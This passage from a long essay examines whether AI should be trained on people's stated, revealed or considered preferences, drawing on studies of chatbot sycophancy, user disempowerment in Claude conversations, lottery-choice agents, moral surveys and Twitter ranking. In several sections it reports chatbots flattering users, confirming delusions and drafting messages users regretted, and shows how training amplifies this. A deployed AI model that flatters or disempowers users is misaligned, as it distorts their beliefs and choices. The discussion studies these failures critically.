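| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

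Yet people rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to consult it again. They also did not seem to notice what was wrong. They often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues report that people described both versions this way about equally often. This weakens the argument that people's reports will reveal harms that a formula omits. It also suggests that ratings are not always better than engagement, since flattery raised both the ratings and people's stated intention to return.

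The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being condemned. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, and everyone who used the critical model got a disapproving reply. Some of them may have had nothing to apologise for, so a lower willingness to apologise isn't always a harm. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence on this point because outside judges had already found the person to be in the wrong.

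### How training can amplify a slight preference

A difference of 9 to 15% in ratings may seem too small to worry about, but training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose a model can answer a request in only two ways, by endorsing the user or by criticising them. With the kind of penalty for drifting from the starting model that Ouyang and colleagues used, the policy with the best total score satisfies

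odds of endorsing after training = odds before training × exp(score gap/λ)

Suppose the starting model endorses the user half the time and raters choose the endorsing answer in 55% of comparisons. The score gap is then the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. The result depends on λ, the weight of the penalty:

| λ | Share of answers that endorse the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
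| 0.05 | 98% |

At λ = 1 the model reproduces the raters' slight preference, but at λ = 0.05 it almost always endorses the user, even though 45% of the raters' choices went the other way. The example assumes that nothing else in training rewards criticism. In practice other signals often do, which may be why OpenAI's model became so much more sycophantic when the company weakened its main signal.

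### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Because they could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, they rated a conversation as severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if the user handed over decisions across many areas of life.

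One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

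Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three problems, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers also tested a reward model on artificial requests. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

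This doesn't prove that users like being disempowered. People who press a rating button may differ from those who don't, and someone who asks for a ready-made message may just be pleased to get one. Sharma and colleagues suggest the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to others. If people would still want to defer after thinking about it, their ratings would match their considered preferences.

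But some users came to regret sending partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written for them, and returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of such harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations and signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because many people would never come back to report a problem. Most of those who had adopted a distorted belief still held it and expressed no regret, so there is no reason to expect them to rate the conversation badly.

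Both this study and the sycophancy experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates they report may be too high or too low for models released in 2026.

### Better raters, better instructions and separate safety signals

A defender of preference training can reply that these are failures of execution. Developers could choose more careful raters, give them better instructions and add other signals for safety. Some evidence supports parts of this reply.

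The instructions given to raters influence what a model learns. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Instructions that correct one fault can cause another, but developers can at least adjust them.

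The evidence on selecting raters is less encouraging. To check whether their results depended on screening, Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters from the same companies without screening them. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. This suggests that the model's popularity extended beyond the screened group, but it isn't evidence that screening changed what raters approved of. Most of the requests were also ordinary, so the result doesn't settle whether screened raters are better at recognising rare or subtle harms.

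There is more support for using signals separate from user ratings. OpenAI said its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over problems such as deception, even if users liked the model. The reward model that sometimes favoured disempowering answers shows that such safeguards can be incomplete, but they may still be much better than user ratings alone.

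However, this reply changes the original claim. Voting was supposed to relieve researchers of choosing an objective, but here they still choose the raters, write the instructions and decide when to overrule the users. Koster and colleagues similarly suggest protecting minorities by adding a term to the training objective, much as the law protects them in a democracy. Stated preferences may well lead to safer and fairer policies when combined with standards that someone else enforces. This claim is more plausible, but it attributes part of the improvement to the standards.

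People could help set the standards too. OpenAI said that it was exploring ways to use "broader, democratic feedback" to decide how ChatGPT behaves by default. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up might still vote for a general rule against flattery. Developers could also ask people for ratings later, when they know how the advice turned out. Players in the investment game had seen ten rounds of payouts before they voted, while a ChatGPT user can rate an answer before acting on it. A later rating would probably reflect the regret of someone who sent a message that wasn't really theirs. It would be less useful when a chatbot has convinced someone of a conspiracy and they are still grateful for the help.

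## Whether people's reports match what they choose

Advocates of training AI on stated preferences assume that people's reports match what they want. Researchers can't observe wants directly, so they usually compare what people say they want with what they choose when the choice has consequences. When the two differ, a system trained on the reports would behave differently from one trained on the choices, so someone has to decide which to trust. A mismatch doesn't prove that the report was wrong, because people also make choices they later regret.

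Some kinds of stated preference are much closer to real choices than others:

| Report | What depends on the answer | What the person has tried |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in the investment game | Earnings in four more rounds | Ten rounds under each rule |
| Written instruction to an AI agent | Whatever the agent then does for the person | Often nothing yet |
| Chatbot user's thumbs-up | Usually nothing for that user | The reply, but often not its consequences |
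| Paid rater's comparison | Usually nothing | Two replies to someone else's request |
| Survey about an imagined dilemma | Nothing | Nothing |

Most economists would treat a vote in the investment game as close to a revealed preference. Each of the four votes moved the chance of playing the final rounds under a given rule by 25 percentage points, so a player who voted carelessly could expect to lose money. The success of Democratic AI is therefore evidence about unusually good reports, made by people who had tried both options and stood to gain from answering truthfully. It is much weaker evidence about the ratings used to train chatbots.

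### Learning a rule by description or by experience

In the investment game, players learned each sharing rule only from its payouts. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes behave differently when they learn about an option from a description rather than experience, especially if the option is risky. They leave open whether their players would have responded differently if someone had explained the rules.

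The difference matters for safety because people who learn from experience can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a sharing rule pays well but has a 1% chance in each round of wiping out the fund. A group that plays ten rounds has about a 90% chance of never seeing this (0.99<sup>10</sup>), so most groups would vote as if there were no such risk. Players who read about the 1% chance would know of it, although they might give it too much weight.

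Koster and colleagues point out that some AI-designed rules may be impossible to put into words, and that people's behaviour probably depends on exactly how the researcher describes a rule. Experiencing a rule doesn't necessarily make it clear either. In the questions after the vote, players rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than strict egalitarianism, although an equal split is about the simplest rule there is. Perhaps they found their payouts under the equal split hard to predict because the amounts depended so heavily on what three other people contributed.

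### What people say when nothing depends on it

Economists have long known that people tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. They call this hypothetical bias, and they measure it by comparing the values people give in an imaginary purchase with those the same or similar people give in a real one. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Across 83 comparisons, the median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one. At that ratio, someone who would actually pay $100 would say they would pay $135. A few studies found far larger ratios. The bias appeared to be smaller when researchers asked people to choose between options rather than name a price.

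If people overstate the value of every option by 35%, the order of the options stays the same, so a system that learns from comparisons should be largely unaffected. But the order can change if they overstate some options more than others. Suppose Ben would give up $60 of profit for a fairer sharing rule and $80 for a quicker payout. In a survey, he overstates the first by half because it sounds generous, and reports the second accurately. His answers then put the fairer rule at $90 and the quicker payout at $80, so he appears to prefer the fairer rule although he would choose the quicker payout.

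### Telling an AI agent or showing it

People may also be unable to put into words what they want, even when they have every reason to try. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with an AI agent that made choices about money for people. They recruited adults in the United States online and analysed 267 subjects after excluding people who wrote uninformative instructions or pasted text into them.

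Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible payments with their probabilities, such as an 80% chance of $40. The subject then described their preferences in a free-form prompt for an AI agent that would later face similar lotteries. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents.

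Ellis and Huang gave one agent the subject's first 13 choices and another agent the prompt the subject had written, and asked each to predict the subject's 13 new choices. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A bonus payment depended on one decision drawn at random from the subject's own or the agents', so subjects had good reason to choose carefully and write a useful prompt. Hypothetical bias therefore can't explain the difference between the two agents.

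| Information the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices between "easy" lotteries | 68% |
| The subject's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI model wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question out of 13. It looks more important compared with the first row, where an agent with no information about the subject got 65% right by predicting what most people would do. The prompt added about six percentage points to that, and the choices added about nine.

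Two choices from either of the more difficult groups of questions were enough to bring the agent up to the level of the prompt. Choices from the easy pairs revealed little about individuals, because one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment, so most people chose the same way.

Ellis and Huang think that subjects struggled to describe their preferences. The best evidence is that a prompt Claude wrote from the same 13 choices did about as well as the choices themselves, so the preferences can be put into words. Claude's prompts were more than six times as long as people's and much more likely to contain terms such as "expected" and "value", while people wrote about the "highest" payment or the "chance" of winning. But when the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts were no more useful than people's own, so some AI models apparently also find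 it hard to describe someone's preferences from their choices.

The advantage of choices was greatest for people whose preferences are hard to summarise. For example, many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, the preference shouldn't reverse. This pattern is related to a paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Subjects could show up to four reversals of this general kind. Among those who showed none, prompts and choices predicted about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the prompt's success by 4.1 percentage points but that of the choices by only 2.6. People who treat certainty as special only in some situations may not know that they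 do, which makes their preferences harder to write down than a simple rule.

Subjects also chose which agent they wanted to act for them. Excluding those whose two agents did equally well, 56% picked the better one, which isn't reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. Most picked the agent they thought would do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from what they believed about the agents. This is perhaps understandable, since the average difference was less than half a question. Still, a developer can't safely leave users to decide between instructions and past choices.

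The developer also can't assume that an AI model will weigh the prompt and the choices neutrally. When an agent had both and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that this difference reflects how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test this.

The experiment does not show that choices are generally better than statements, because it concerned lotteries that affected only the subject, and the second set of questions closely resembled the first. The researchers also treated later choices as the correct answers, which favours an agent that has seen earlier choices. An agent that accurately predicts the risks someone takes isn't necessarily serving them well if they regret taking those risks. Ellis and Huang note that in other settings, what people say and what they do might differ because they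 are tempted to put the present first or want to give a socially acceptable answer. In such cases, they add, it may be unclear which reflects the person's true preference.

### Questions that leave out an answer

A report can also be misleading because the question didn't allow the answer the person would have given. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) described in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Respondents must decide which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill. The case is a variation on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 (*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*). The groups differ in features such as age, gender and social status, and researchers infer from many such answers how much weight people give to each feature. Millions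 of people from over 200 countries took part (*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*).

Respondents to the original survey could not ask the car to ignore a feature. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age still had to pick either the child or the pensioner, and the survey counted the answer as a preference for one of them. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added the option of having the car treat the two sides equally, and most people chose it. This result casts doubt on whether the original answers were preferences about how cars should behave.

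Training on forced choices could produce a policy that few people asked for. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want cars to ignore age and 20 want them to spare the younger person. If everyone has to choose, the 80 split evenly, so the younger person gets 40 + 20 = 60 of the 100 choices. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, a policy that initially spared the younger and older person equally often would end up sparing the younger person about 98% of the time. More data would not help, because forced choices don't distinguish having no preference from having a weak one.

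The forced choice has some justification, because a car whose brakes have failed will hit somebody and "treat them equally" doesn't determine whom. But a rule can determine this without considering who the people are, for instance by always keeping the car in its lane. According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, many researchers intend such surveys to inform the debate, show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, and provide initial numbers for formal models of decisions, not to decide how cars behave. On that view, the Moral Machine's answers are evidence about people's intuitions under pressure, and using them directly as a training target would be a different and much riskier step, even before anyone averages them across groups.

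Researchers use the same kind of data to study how AI systems should combine preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effects of several such methods with people's answers to trolley problems and to questions about who should get a donated kidney. These methods can't recover an answer that the original survey didn't offer.

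### The same question on different days

If someone gives opposite answers to the same question on different days, the answers can't both match what the person wants, unless they have changed their mind. Most surveys that collect moral preferences for AI systems ask each question only once, so they can't detect this. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repetition harder to notice.

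In one case from the larger of the two studies, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The descriptions also covered weight and ability to work. Answers split 53% to 47%, and on average people departed from their own more common answer about 14% of the time, or nearly three times in 20 showings. Someone flipping a coin would have done so about 41% of the time. In cases where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their more common answer at least 99% of the time.

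Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers in controversial cases around 10–18% of the time across the two studies, though their results for the individual cases that divided people come to about 10–14%. The analysis covers only 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. Five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to every repeated case.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual answer. They took longer when they did so (13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1, in the case above), and they changed their answers more often when the researchers' model of their priorities rated the two patients similarly. People seem to have found these choices difficult because the patients were so close, but the survey gave them no way to say so. Someone who saw the two patients as equally deserving still had to choose one each time,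 just as respondents to the Moral Machine had to choose a group.

Inconsistency of this kind does limited damage to training, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for some wavering between close options. But the model assumes that the scores themselves stay fixed, and a larger study by some of the same researchers suggests that some people's scores change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who had answered kidney questions in at least three sessions. Depending on the case, people changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models were slightly less similar the further apart the sessions were.

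Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict what people would choose. The models made more mistakes for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones, with a gap of 16 percentage points for one common method. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict both of two contradictory answers to the same question. In three out of four tests, models of the least stable participants also became less accurate over time after training, which is more worrying for a system that is trained once and then kept in use. The study covered only about two weeks, and changes over years might be larger.

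*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper on kidney allocation, proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to express deeply held views than momentary judgments. This should reduce the effect of a bad mood or a lapse in attention. Repeated questioning is less helpful when answers drift in one direction. The most stable participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have got tired, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and would also have to collect people's reasons.

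### When behaviour is the worse guide

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists have traditionally preferred to observe what people do rather than ask them what they want, because statements may fail to predict behaviour or may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. Social media companies likewise choose what to show mostly by predicting which posts users will click on, share, reply to or linger over, and they treat this engagement as a sign of what users want.

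Milli and colleagues tested that assumption on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison with recent tweets matters because it accounts for whom the user chose to follow, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets even when tweets are ranked by date.

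The engagement-based ranking showed users tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to their political opponents than the ranking by date did, in each case by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). Its political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Users said that the engagement-based tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

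Twitter users rated the tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking only slightly higher overall than those in the ranking by date, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by engagement. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred the engagement-based ranking.

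The researchers then simulated a ranking by stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each user had seen, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those chosen by the engagement-based ranking, and they left readers happier. This supports the claim that asking people can lead to better policies than observing them, a claim the InstructGPT results couldn't test.

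But the improvement was one-sided. The ranking became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It became less hostile because it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two rankings in how readers felt about either side. A platform that followed these reports might be more pleasant for each user but reduce contact between the two sides without reducing their contempt for each other.

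It's hard to know how far this would carry over to a real platform. Half of the tweets came from the engagement-based ranking, so users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The analysis was also exploratory, and no one used the simulated ranking for any length of time. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. However, the tie-breaker was based on the researchers' idea of what a good feed should contain, not on users' answers about what they wanted to see.

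Choices were a good guide to what people wanted in the lottery experiment because each one was deliberate and nobody had designed the lotteries to hold the subject's attention. Engagement was a poor guide on Twitter because people often react to a post before deciding whether they want to see it. It misleads most when people can easily act without thinking, or when the harm comes later, as with an hour lost to arguments. Stated preferences are least reliable when people are asked about a situation they have never been in, have trouble describing what they want, or gain nothing from answering accurately.

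People's reports and their choices have different weaknesses, so it often makes sense to use both. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven content platforms, who agreed that many platforms already include predicted survey answers in their rankings and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. A developer can be more confident in either source when the two agree, but when they disagree, more data of the same kind won't show which one to believe. Anna, for example, told her partners that she favoured an equal split and then joined the fund that paid by amount. She may have been polite in the discussion, or taken the better-paying fund without much thought. If she still doesn't know that Clara invested all her savings, neither her answer nor her choice reflects a fact that would have changed her mind.

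## Considered preferences: what people would want on reflection

Someone can report exactly what they want and still regret getting it. Suppose Anna, Ben, Clara and David share a fund of $10,000 that earns 10% a year, and they have to choose between two rules for paying it out. One pays each of them $750 a year and the other pays $250. Ben wants an income that will last at least 20 years. He votes for $750 because it is more money, and nobody has told him what the rule would do to the fund:

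| Year | Fund with interest | Paid to the four | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $8,800 | $3,000 | $5,800 |
| 3 | $6,380 | $3,000 | $3,380 |
| 4 | $3,718 | $3,000 | $718 |
| 5 | $790 | $790 | $0 |

Under the rule he voted for, Ben would collect about $3,200 in total and nothing after the fifth year. The $250 rule pays out only the interest, so over 20 years it would bring him $5,000 and leave the $10,000 untouched. Ben voted sincerely and would have chosen the same way with money at stake, but a system trained on votes like his would still learn to empty the fund. Accurate reports of people's preferences therefore aren't enough if people would want something else after reflection.

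### Missing facts, poor reasoning and adaptation

Ben lacks a fact, and learning it would probably change his vote. Poor reasoning is different because the person already has the facts. Anna might know that a business has no customers and still vote to invest more, only because she doesn't want to waste the $5,000 she has already spent and can't get back. People who rate a chatbot's flattery highly may be making either mistake.

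Adaptation is harder to correct, because the person's wants have adjusted to bad circumstances. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the political theorist Jon Elster explains it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If a policy only has to satisfy the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he dislikes them only because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for withholding them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

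An adaptive preference can look like one formed by learning about an option, but it tends to reverse when the person's circumstances change back, whereas a learned preference usually lasts. Unlike the self-mastery the Stoics recommended, it forms without the person's awareness, and nobody else has to intend it. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster thinks subjects lower their hopes because constant frustration is hard to bear, not because the rulers planned it.

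Elster tentatively proposes a test for whether a person's circumstances have shaped their preferences. Losing some options may make a person indifferent between things they used to rank, but it shouldn't reverse the ranking. In his example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, the same person comes to prefer being a guard to being a prisoner, and even to being free. The reversal suggests that the camp has shaped the preference.

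The test only works for people whose options have changed, so it can't detect an adaptation that began in childhood. Martha Nussbaum describes such cases from India in *Women and Human Development*. One is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not be promoted. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest or think any of this was wrong. Unlike the fox who gave up the grapes, she had no earlier ambition to abandon.

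Ratings can be badly misleading in such cases. Nussbaum cites a survey, often discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, that was carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tend to be worse off in health and nutrition. A system that sent doctors based on these ratings would have given a widower about 18 times the priority of a widow.

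Ratings can also fall when a policy is helping. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they didn't consider their conditions unhealthy and apparently felt no anger about them. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were glad of the improvements and wouldn't have gone back, but their discontent had risen sharply. A system trained to maximise satisfaction would have had a reason to avoid the programme.

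One could argue that these women hadn't adapted, and that they had always wanted to be healthy but just didn't know their water was making them ill. Their problem would then be the same as Ben's. This is plausible for the water but less so for Jayamma, who knew what the men earned. According to Nussbaum, she lacked the idea that she had a right to anything better.

Nussbaum also objects that Elster condemns too much. She gave up her childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and children who want to fly like birds soon stop wanting to. They have adjusted their wishes to what is possible, much as the fox did, and are probably better off for it. She argues that we can tell a harmful adaptation from a sensible one only if we have an account of what people are entitled to, such as basic health and equal treatment. If she is right, we cannot establish that Jayamma's preferences are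 faulty from data about those preferences alone.

### Four definitions of a considered preference

Several writers have tried to define what a person would want without such faults. The economist John Harsanyi, in another chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi holds that only someone's own preferences can determine what is good for them, so when we say that Ben wants something that is bad for him, we can only mean that it conflicts with something he wants at a deeper level. Ben wants 20 years of income but is voting for five, so his true preference is the $250 rule.

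Harsanyi excludes true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. If three of the four investors want to give Clara nothing because they resent her, he would ignore that preference. He would count it if they wanted her share for themselves, since he doesn't exclude ordinary self-interest. Whether Clara keeps her share would then depend on how someone weighs her loss against their gains.

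The philosopher Richard Brandt described the process of reflection in more detail in 1979. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person considers the available facts clearly and repeatedly, without pressure from authority, rewards or punishments, and without language that praises or condemns. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process. He expected the process to remove desires that rest on false beliefs or unusual examples, aversions that a culture passes on without a basis in experience, and desires that early deprivation has exaggerated. Nussbaum recounts his example of a desire exaggerated by deprivation, which came from a letter to a newspaper advice column. A wealthy man who had grown up poor was so anxious to save for his old age that he ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes.

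Suppose Ben also grew up poor. Someone shows him the table, he understands it, and he still wants $750 a year because he only feels safe with cash in hand. Harsanyi's definition may now support his vote, depending on whether anxiety counts as a state of mind unsuited to rational choice. Brandt's definition supports it only if Ben's wish for cash wouldn't fade however often he went over the figures.

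It isn't obvious why surviving this process should make a desire rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, distinguishes two readings. On one, any desire that survives is rational for that reason alone, even a cruel one. On the other, some desires survive because they are already rational, but then we need to know what makes them rational. Piper concludes that Brandt has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

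Peter Railton, another philosopher, proposed in the 1980s that we think of the idealised person as an adviser, so that what is good for Ben is what a fully informed and rational Ben would want the actual Ben to want. A fully informed Ben would have no use for an annual statement of the fund's accounts, but he would want the actual Ben to read it. He would also know how anxious the actual Ben gets without cash, so he might recommend a compromise, such as the fund paying each person $400 in the first year and $235 a year after that, which it could sustain indefinitely.

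In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea from one person to the whole of humanity. He wanted to specify a goal for an AI system far more intelligent than people. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

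In his full proposal, Yudkowsky goes much further and asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". The AI system would predict this for everyone and act where the predicted wishes agree. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short when Ben learns that the fund will run out, since he would accept the point at once. It is longer, and the prediction less certain, if we ask whether he would still want cash in hand after becoming the calmer person he wishes he were.

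Yudkowsky suggests measuring this agreement by the strength and consistency of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong and consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also wants the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the investors' case, the system could block the $750 rule without much agreement if it predicted that they would regret emptying the fund, but it would need far more agreement to impose a particular replacement. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

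None of this is a training method for current systems. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, presents the proposal as something to try only with an extremely advanced system, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

### Can anyone know what they would want?

These definitions all give the same answer for the Ben who simply hasn't seen the table, but they are harder to apply when the choice is about how to live. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one person could be fully informed about such a choice. To advise Clara on whether to leave the village where she grew up, her idealised self would have to know both village and city life from experience. But Clara experiences the village as someone who has never known anything else,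 and an adviser who remembers the city can't experience it that way. If the adviser forgets the city in order to do so, she can no longer compare the two.

Rosati also asked why Clara should defer to such an adviser. Anyone with that much experience might have a very different personality, and Clara could reasonably doubt that this person's wishes determine what is good for her. Elster saw a similar drawback in a more practical scheme, in which people would be brought up in the countryside every second year. They would be better informed when they chose where to live, but he thought they would have "less character".

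A defender can reply that most policies don't require this much knowledge. Ben can choose between $750 and $250 by reading a table with five rows, without experiencing every possible life. The players in the investment game tried each rule for ten rounds before voting. This reply works for many decisions about money, but people also ask chatbots whether to leave a marriage or a religion. An AI system that claimed to know what they would want on reflection would be making the kind of comparison that Sobel and Rosati think may be impossible.

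The result may also depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. If Anna first heard the case for rewarding whoever supplied the most money, she might then think of Clara's claim as a request for charity. If she first heard that Clara had risked everything she owned, she might think of her own larger share as luck. She would end up with the same facts either way but could reach opposite conclusions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that nothing about the person shows which way is correct. If he is right, someone has to choose which way to use.

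Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem. He calls it "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or could go several ways, and he wants the system to leave such matters open. If we ran Ben's reflection in 100 different orders, he might reject the $750 rule in 95 of them, choosing the $250 rule in 55 and Railton's kind of compromise in 40. We could then be fairly confident that he would reject the $750 rule on reflection, but not about what he would choose instead. Leaving that choice open is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it gives the AI system little guidance on questions where people's conclusions depend heavily on what they hear first.

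### Paternalism and the loss of a check

If an AI system acts on what people would want on reflection instead of what they say they want, somebody has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. Nussbaum argues that Harsanyi and Brandt both rely on value judgments to decide this while claiming to use only the person's own preferences. For instance, Brandt needs a view of how much someone ought to want money to call a desire for it "exaggerated". Nussbaum makes a similar point about videos shown by SEWA, an Indian association of self-employed women. When poor women saw women like themselves employed as health workers or making films, they gained the confidence to try new things. Violent pornography can also change how women see themselves. We call the first change an improvement and the second a harm because we already think self-respect is valuable, a judgment that isn't part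 of the definition of a true preference.

Developers would face the same choice, and they could easily present their own values as what users "really" want. Critics have long made this accusation against feminists who challenge women's acceptance of bad treatment, asking what right they have to tell women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that the aim should be to make options available, not to force anyone to use them, so a woman with a right to equal pay could still choose to stay at home. Nussbaum also replies that people's wishes still count for something, as when the women in Andhra Pradesh said they wouldn't return to their old way of living.

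However, later approval can also be adaptive. Elster discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, but who would prefer city life once he was there. If he prefers it because he has learned something about the city, he will probably still prefer it after going back to the farm. But if he has only got used to it, he will get used to the farm again, and will approve of wherever he happens to be. Elster points out that we could then ignore his preferences, since he would come to approve of any decision. So a developer can't justify overruling users just by predicting that they will be grateful afterwards.

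The more practical objection is that no one can vote as their idealised self. If Ben objects to a rule, a system trained on stated preferences has to treat his objection as evidence against it. A system that follows an estimate of his considered preferences can attribute the objection to ignorance, and Ben can't prove otherwise. Developers can test a reward model by comparing its predictions with new votes, but they have no votes by fully informed people to test the estimate against. Even Harsanyi, who wants to base morality on true preferences, concedes that we often lack reliable information about them.

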